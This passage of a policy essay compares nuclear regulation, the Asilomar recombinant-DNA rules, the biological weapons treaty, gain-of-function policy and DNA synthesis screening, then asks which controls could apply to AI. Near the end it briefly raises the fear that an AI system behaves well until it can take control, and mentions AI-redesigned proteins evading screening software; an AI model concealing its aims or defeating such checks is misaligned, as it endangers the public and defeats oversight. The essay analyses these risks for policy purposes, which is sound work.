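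High costs mattered because utilities burned coal instead. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause nearly 200 deaths a year at that rate. The coal figure comes from European plants, and cleaner plants kill fewer people, but nuclear power would still be safer even if that figure were a hundred times too high.

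Interest rates also rose steeply in the 1970s. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion evenly over six years and borrows at 5 per cent. It owes about $1.17 billion when the plant opens. If construction takes twelve years, it owes about $1.37 billion at 5 per cent interest and $2.24 billion at 12 per cent. Cohen attributed the whole cost of delay to regulators, but high interest rates made delays much more expensive.

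Growth in demand for electricity also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors and sometimes slowed construction of the others because they didn't yet need the power.

Coal plants faced the same economy, so comparing them with nuclear plants is the best way to separate these causes. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found in 1981 that the real cost of building a coal plant rose by 68 per cent between 1971 and 1978, partly because of new pollution rules, while the cost of a nuclear plant rose by 142 per cent. So something particular to nuclear power roughly doubled the increase. Komanoff thought regulators had a defensible reason for tightening the rules, because a country with more reactors needs each one to be safer to keep the total risk of an accident the same.

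Management also contributed to the rise in construction costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American nuclear construction and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was probably a response to regulation. But they found that workers on recent projects installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry had expected, which is hard to blame on the NRC alone.

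The NRC licensed the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2012, and the owners expected to pay about $14 billion. The reactors were finished in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of around $35 billion. The builders had started with an incomplete design and had trouble with prefabricated parts, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Regulators also contributed, because a rule about aircraft crashes had earlier forced Westinghouse to redesign the building around the reactor. Still, most of the overrun came after the NRC had licensed the reactors.

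Regulation was therefore a major cause of rising costs in the 1970s, but loosening it now wouldn't bring back 1967 prices.

### The limit on liability

Nuclear companies also received an exception in their favour. In 1957 private insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability at $560 million and had the government cover most of that. Today each plant buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion, so the American system would have paid for about 8 per cent of it.

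By Shavell's reasoning, a liability cap like this makes safety rules more necessary because the owners pay for only part of the harm. Replacing the NRC with lawsuits would therefore also require repealing the Price-Anderson Act.

Congress meant the cap to be temporary and set the law to expire after ten years. It has kept renewing the law, most recently in 2024, when it extended the cap to 2065. An expiry date forces people to discuss a measure again, but it may not be enough to end the measure when a well-organised industry benefits from it.

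### The 2025 order to rewrite the rules

In May 2025 President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise all its regulations. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), states that only two of the reactors the agency has approved since 1978 have begun commercial operation. He gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and limited the hourly fees it could collect if it took longer. The order also calls for strict limits on when officials may demand design changes during construction, which would address one of the oldest complaints about the agency.

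Trump also told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model, and to consider fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA but kept the model. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency found no scientific basis for declaring any dose categorically safe. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) had argued that studies consistently fail to find significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly, and that ALARA should not apply below 5 rem a year.

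Studies would usually fail to find harm from low doses of radiation even if it existed. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer anyway, and the US National Academies estimated in 2006 that a dose of 10 rem would cause about one extra case per hundred people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 41 per cent, researchers would need about 38,000 people who had received that dose and as many who had not. For a dose of 1 rem, they would need about 3.8 million in each group. The dispute over low doses may therefore never end, and neither side can fairly treat the other's lack of proof as evidence that the other is wrong.

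| Change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expiry dates for some rules | In force since January |
| Applicants may reuse test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military authorised | Final in October |
| Fixed schedules for contested hearings | Apply to cases opened from 3 December |
| A smaller role for the agency's safety advisers | Due in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive |
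| End of ALARA | Proposed in July, possible in early 2027 |
| New licensing rules for reactors | Proposed in July, at 553 pages |

National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes the hearings rule as the biggest change to the agency's procedures since 2004. The rule does not change the standards a reactor must meet. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) calls the licensing proposal possibly the most consequential in a generation, but it will have no effect unless the agency adopts it. The Energy Department has moved faster, dropping ALARA for its own reactors in 2025 without asking for public comment.

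These changes show that a deregulating president can change even the NRC, after about half a century. We don't yet know whether reactors will be cheaper, because nobody has had time to build one under the new rules. The agency is also losing staff it needs. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress that the most experienced staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. Inexperienced reviewers with a deadline could miss a real danger or ask for needless changes.

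### The biologists' pause

Early research on recombinant DNA raised similar fears. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium E. coli. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and E. coli lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

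In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have followed it.

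About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should come next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated danger. They also added a new kind of precaution, using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists reportedly became more focused after lawyers at the meeting warned that they might have to pay damages if someone fell ill.

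The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, P2 added restrictions on who could enter, P3 required special cabinets and air pressure that kept germs in, and P4 was a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of E. coli, EK2 was a strain of which fewer than one in 100 million bacteria would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a strain that animal tests had shown to be equally unlikely to survive. Copying monkey or human genes required P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

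These rules were a burden. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, because it needed a P4 facility to work on the human insulin gene. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech won the race to make human insulin by building the gene from chemicals. Because the guidelines depended on where the DNA came from, they delayed Gilbert's team but didn't cover Genentech's work on the same product.

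### How the biologists' rules came off

Evidence about the risks came quickly. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of E. coli survived so poorly in people that adding foreign genes was very unlikely to turn it into a germ that could cause an epidemic. The same year, researchers discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a stray animal gene would usually do nothing in a bacterium.

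NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They reported in 1979 that the live bacteria had infected none of the mice.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and again in 1980, when it moved most work with the laboratory strain down to P1. Researchers could now use an ordinary bench for experiments that had required containment close to that of a germ-warfare laboratory.

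Some of the people who had raised the alarm came to regret it. Watson opposed the rules at Asilomar and later said that signing the 1974 letter had been a mistake, since nobody had any evidence of danger. Stanley Cohen complained in the journal Science in 1977 that the public had taken a precaution against imaginary hazards as a sign that the hazards were real. But Berg still thought decades later that Asilomar had earned the public's trust and so allowed the research to grow, though he accepted that millions of experiments had produced no documented harm to public health.

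Watson and Cohen were right about the danger of most of this work, but that doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. It lasted seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, at a time when nobody had fed the bacteria to a mouse. Their complaint is much stronger against the three years of strict rules that followed. (Asilomar dealt with accidents in ordinary laboratories, and experiments on dangerous pathogens are a separate question.)

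### Why one set of rules shrank and the other grew

The people who wrote the biologists' rules wanted to do the experiments, so they lost by keeping P4 containment if it was unnecessary. NRC officials gain nothing when someone builds a reactor, but they will get the blame if it melts down, just as an FDA reviewer does for approving a harmful drug. This difference alone doesn't justify letting an industry regulate itself, because the biologists had the same motive to relax the rules whether or not the experiments were safe. They persuaded others because they had evidence that outsiders could examine.

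They could get that evidence at little expense, since an experiment with a few cages of mice could have shown that Berg's worst fear was correct. No comparable experiment can settle the effects of a tenth of a rem of radiation, and measuring how often reactor safety systems work would require putting hundreds of reactors through meltdown conditions. Nuclear power also had accidents. If altered bacteria had made even a few laboratory workers seriously ill in 1977, the guidelines would probably have expanded.

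The rules were also easy to change. The NIH could revise its guidelines after advice from a standing committee and a period of public comment. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research by law. Scientists cited the Falmouth results in lobbying against the bills, and none passed. If one had, biologists might have needed another act of Congress to undo it.

Finally, almost nobody profited from keeping the biologists' rules, whereas utilities and some suppliers could profit from the nuclear ones. State officials let utilities earn a fixed return on what they invested, so at 10 per cent, a plant that cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion could bring its owner another $100 million a year. That gave utilities little reason to fight expensive requirements until the 1980s, when states began refusing to make customers pay for overruns. Suppliers already qualified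 to sell nuclear parts also benefited when it was hard for others to qualify.

Two cases can't establish which of these differences mattered most, but they count against the claim that every exception grows. They also give little support to the idea that exceptions spread from one industry to another, since Congress deregulated airline fares in 1978, while the rules for reactors were multiplying.

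### Writing an exception that can end

An expiry date is the most obvious safeguard, and the NRC has just tried it. In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), the agency set some of its regulations to expire in January 2027 unless it extends them. It mostly chose rules that were duplicates or that nobody used, including a procedure for fast hearings that no one had ever requested. It exempted the great majority of its regulations, saying that they protect the public or belong to the licensing system that Congress authorised. The only important safety rule on the list covered aircraft crashes. A second notice (2026) withdrew that rule's expiry date after the NRC received eleven comments and found that some raised serious objections to letting the rule lapse.

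Adding an expiry date to a rule that people already rely on is harder than including one from the start. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) notes that some of the NRC's future rules will expire after at most five years.

Expiry dates carry a risk, because a legislature may let a useful control lapse by failing to act. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a control will still be necessary in five years, that losing it would then do $100 billion of harm, and that legislators fail to act half the time. Automatic expiry has an expected cost of $10 billion. Without it, legislators may fail to repeal a control that is no longer needed. Over the following five years, the expected cost of that failure is $2 billion for a testing rule that costs $1 billion a year, and $40 billion for a ban that costs $20 billion a year. With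 these invented figures, the ban should expire automatically and the testing rule shouldn't.

Legislators can also tie a control to a measurement, as the NIH tied containment to what the bacteria could do. For AI and biology, they could require safeguards on models above a set level of ability, and agree to drop the requirement if large trials like Hong and colleagues' showed that the models didn't help novices or trained scientists. They would have to specify the trial beforehand, or each side would reject a result it disliked. A threshold based only on the cost of training can't be used this way, because it doesn't measure what a model can do.

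This works much less well for the fear that an AI system will behave well until it can take control. Nobody has an equivalent of the mouse experiment to test that fear, so a control based on it could last as long as the argument about low doses of radiation. Someone who supports such a control but distrusts the state has an especially strong reason to want an expiry date and a limit on what each further safeguard may cost. The $5,200 figure is such a limit. It might have prevented many of the complaints about ALARA if plants and inspectors had consistently followed it.

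An exception also needs someone whose job is to propose changing it. The NRC's safety advisers could recommend a new rule or a revision and expect an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the agency now plans to end that power, as part of a change that would save about $390,000 a year. A deregulating government would do better to keep a committee like that and ask it each year which rules no longer justify their cost.

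## Whether controls on dangerous biology have worked

Most supporters of deregulation accept the ban on biological weapons, which has been in place for more than fifty years, so it is a good test of what an exception can achieve. These supporters agree much less about research on dangerous germs, which can also lead to vaccines, or about who may buy the DNA needed for that research.

### A weapon that Nixon could do without

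On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. American military doctrine had treated the stockpile as a way to deter a germ attack and to retaliate in kind. Nixon renounced the use of biological weapons even in retaliation, without waiting for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

In public, Nixon said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. There were also military reasons. Germs act slowly, a change of wind can ruin an attack, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them as a deterrent. Biological weapons were also cheap, so American research risked showing poorer countries how to make a weapon of mass destruction. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, another motive was to help win the Senate's approval for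 the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the Senate gave in 1974.

Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept research for defence. His instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, even allowed officials to study how an enemy might attack if protecting people required it. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. But Nixon thought he could do without these weapons, so his decision is a poor guide to whether governments would give up something they valued more.

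### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its nearly 190 member countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them as weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of germs, it covers any pathogen invented later. But a government can claim that an anthrax factory makes vaccines, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise.

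The treaty provides no inspectors to check compliance. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors in. American officials also doubted that inspections would work, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections fairly easily because it had already given up its biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself.

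In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the secrets of drug companies and American defence laboratories.

### The Soviet programme, and what exposed it

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

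In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant. They could do this only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The accident did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned how large it was when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

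Iraq also cheated. It made biological weapons in the 1980s, after signing the treaty but before ratifying it. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had far more power than the treaty gives anyone, yet Iraq denied everything for four years, and visits to its factories did not expose the weapons work. Iraq began to confess in 1995, when the inspectors used purchase records to show that it had imported much more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used.

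The treaty has probably still done some good. A government that wants biological weapons must now hide them, which makes them harder to test and to use as a threat, and hardly any government defends them in public. But nobody knows how many countries would have built them without a treaty, since Nixon's military reasons for giving them up apply to other countries too. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of running biological weapons programmes.

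The treaty also does little to stop individuals. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's defence laboratory, although some outside experts doubt its evidence. If the FBI was right, the attack came from the kind of defensive research that Nixon had allowed to continue.

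Members are still discussing how to strengthen the treaty. In 2022 they set up a working group, which needs every member's consent to agree on anything. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) says the February session ended with modest progress and a procedural report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) says the August session ended the same way, after the group's main draft went through its fifth, sixth and seventh revisions in about a week. The United Nations scheduled the last session for 7 to 11 December. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with the help of AI, but AI can't detect violations without access to evidence of them.

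### Research that makes germs more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams of virologists announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape and start one.

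Germs have escaped from laboratories. The SARS virus did so in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the natural outbreak had ended. An influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

The size of the risk is much less certain. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, calculated a risk many orders of magnitude smaller.

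In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them continue. In December 2017, the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a review, in which a panel of officials would weigh the risks and benefits of any proposed experiment likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. But the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it to the panel, and the panel saw only a handful of proposals over the next several years.

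The Biden administration's 2024 policy was broader. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it combined two systems, one for research that someone might misuse and one for pathogens with pandemic potential. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Trump signed an order to replace it on 5 May.

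### The order of May 2025

Trump's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The government could also hold a university responsible for a violation by one of its scientists.

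Trump's stated reasons for his order on gain-of-function research were that an accident could kill huge numbers of people, that the Biden administration had supervised the research too loosely and paid for some of it in China, and that Covid-19 had revealed the danger. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* objected to the last reason. The origin of Covid is still in dispute, but the case for caution doesn't depend on settling it. Covid has killed at least 7 million people, so even a 10 per cent chance that such research caused it would mean an expected toll of at least 700,000 deaths.

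Although the administration is committed to deregulation, most of the order concerns what the government itself funds. A libertarian who thinks the state shouldn't fund risky experiments can support that part without making an exception, because a scientist who loses a grant is still free to seek private money. The order also calls for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" research that the government doesn't fund. That would be an exception to deregulation, and it is the part on which officials have made the least progress.

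| What the order required | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of dangerous research that the government funds | At once | Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, which were still on hold in September 2026 |
| New rules for screening DNA orders | August 2025 | Issued in November 2026, with full effect in October 2027 |
| A new policy on dangerous research | September 2025 | Issued in July 2026 |
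| A strategy for privately funded research | November 2025 | Left to a working group in July 2026 |

The suspensions began quickly. On 18 June 2025, the NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to review all their projects and report the dangerous ones (Elliott, 2025). Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

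### What the 2026 policy forbids

The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for experiments likely to have any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow. These results include making a germ easier to spread and bringing back an extinct one. Scientists could no longer use federal money to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus, whose published genome had alarmed Kurzweil and Joy. The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Immune systems might be unable to fight them. Work done only on a computer remains unrestricted unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

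If one of these results is only a possibility, an independent body must review the experiment, normally within 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is dangerous, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it isn't. This fixes part of the 2017 system, in which hardly anybody checked a funder's decision that a project needed no review.

Scientists mostly object to the policy's vagueness. Earlier rules focused on particular germs, while this one applies to anything biological that could cause disease or other harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. But the virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous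 GOF research*, welcomes the flexibility because no list could foresee every dangerous experiment.

Suppose scientists submit 5,000 proposals a year that involve germs, of which 20 are dangerous, and nervous researchers also refer 5 per cent of the harmless ones for review. Reviewers would then examine about 250 harmless proposals to catch 20 dangerous ones. If each harmless project waits three months, together they lose about 62 years of work every year. Stopping a single dangerous project would easily justify that loss on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, but on Fouchier's estimate even stopping all 20 would not.

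The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to explain the rules to universities. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their own reviewers. The older suspensions continue until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place, so a delay by officials also keeps the tuberculosis projects on hold.

The NIH is rewriting the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. In an August draft, the NIH (2026) proposed extending them to every biological hazard while removing "red tape for low-risk research". Someone who wants strict rules only for the worst dangers should welcome both changes, if officials can tell which research is low-risk.

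### Checking orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy at least some of their DNA from companies. A scientist sends a company a sequence of letters, and the company builds the molecule. In DNA synthesis screening, the company's software compares the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous germs and toxins, and its staff check the customer's identity and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether to fill the order.

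Companies began screening nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software. The government issued guidance in 2010, but a company that followed it had to pay for checks that its rivals could skip.

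The Biden administration's 2024 rules required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened, but companies largely vouched for themselves. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the requirement and called for enforcement that didn't rely on a company's word. It also called for companies to share information about suspicious customers, so that customers rejected by one company couldn't simply go to another. The plan's reason was that AI might help malicious people make pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

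On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, 15 months after the deadline in the May 2025 order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements:

- Anyone with federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 letters, verify their customers and keep records for eight years or more.
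- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, which must report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI.
- New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties are like those for dangerous research, including up to five years without federal funding.

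### The cost to honest customers

Screening gene orders burdens legitimate scientists very little. Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1 per cent of them. If an expert spends half an hour on each flagged order, at $80 an hour, the reviews cost $40,000 a year. That is 40 cents an order, compared with perhaps $100 for a typical gene. Two non-profit groups give screening software away, so even a small company can afford it.

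The cost would rise if the software raised many more false alarms. Short stretches of DNA are more likely than long ones to also appear in harmless organisms, so a rule that covers shorter orders may need better software or more experts. If the share of orders flagged rose to 5 per cent, reviews would still cost only $2 an order, but 5,000 customers a year would have to wait. According to Congress Docket, one Senate bill has measures to limit these delays, including faster review for established institutions and exemptions for harmless sequences.

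This is why screening appeals to people who usually oppose regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Major American suppliers also support a law that would cover the whole market, and they would gain from it because their careless competitors would face the same costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts regulatory capture among the risks, but in this case the rule that suits the careful companies may also be the right one.

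### What the checks miss

Published tests have found gaps in screening. In one FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders related to the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The researchers received nothing infectious, but the suppliers should have asked more questions.

In October 2025 a study in Science found that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers worked only on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The Hindustan Times column notes that screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the study appeared. This is a much better outcome than the Sverdlovsk cover-up, and it was possible because the researchers wanted the companies to succeed. But newer design software may require another fix, so someone has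 to keep paying for tests and updates.

Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, calls compulsory verification under the new US policy on synthetic DNA real progress, but he says NIST has much to do in a short time and may not get the funds (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall adds that the policy covers only newly sold benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

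The larger gap is that privately funded buyers can still get DNA from a supplier that screens nobody. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, while DNA stays cheap and easy for honest customers to buy. If 80 per cent screened and caught nine dangerous orders in ten, someone who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, and the FBI might contact them. Someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid that risk. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants public information to be too vague to show which suppliers those are.

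A law that covered every supplier would be a better solution. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and Senate, and in June 2026 scientists and former White House officials signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Congress hasn't passed either bill.

American rules don't bind foreign suppliers that sell only abroad. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member governments must approve them. Hopkins suggests that the American market might do more than diplomacy, because foreign companies that want to sell to American laboratories will have to screen.

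### Which of these controls AI could have

| Control in biology | Its main limit | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A ban without inspection | Governments can cheat for decades | A treaty against training the most capable models |
| A condition on research grants | It doesn't bind people with private money | Conditions on government contracts |
| A check on each DNA order | Buyers can go to a supplier that doesn't check | Checks on chip buyers, and filters on models that companies run themselves |
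| Secure storage of a few dangerous germs | One forgotten or stolen sample can defeat it | Security for model weights |

A ban on training frontier models would be easier to check than the biological weapons treaty but harder to agree on. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, while a data centre large enough to train a frontier model needs huge amounts of electricity and is visible from space. Inspectors would still need access to find out what its computers were doing. More importantly, governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military power, so they would have much stronger reasons to cheat than Nixon had to keep American biological weapons. Without inspections, a training ban would probably restrain only the countries that intended to obey it.

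Conditions on public money are a weak control on AI because the largest developers get their money from investors and customers. Anthropic, for example, could afford to lose its contract with the Department of War. But a university biologist who loses federal funding for five years may have to close their laboratory.

Chip sales are harder to screen than orders for synthetic DNA, although chips look like a similar place to apply controls because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones. A DNA supplier can read the sequence it is about to make, but a chip seller can check only who is buying and how many, not whether the customer will use the chips to predict the weather or to train a dangerous model. A chip also keeps working for years, and the buyer can resell it or rent it to someone else.

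A large developer that runs its own models is more like a DNA company, because it can read each request before the model answers. OpenAI already filters requests about hacking. DNA companies were in roughly this position in the mid-2000s, when careful companies screened orders by choice and nobody made the others do it. A government could require AI filters, as a federal agency will soon require DNA screening, and have outsiders test them. The filters would burden ordinary users little if they rarely blocked harmless requests, but they face a harder task than DNA screening software because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question.

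No filter on a company's computers can stop someone who has downloaded the model. Published weights are like a benchtop DNA machine with no lock, except that anyone can copy them for almost nothing. The nearest comparison for weights that a company keeps secret is smallpox, which governments agreed to keep in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of it. Officials could collect and destroy those vials, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice.
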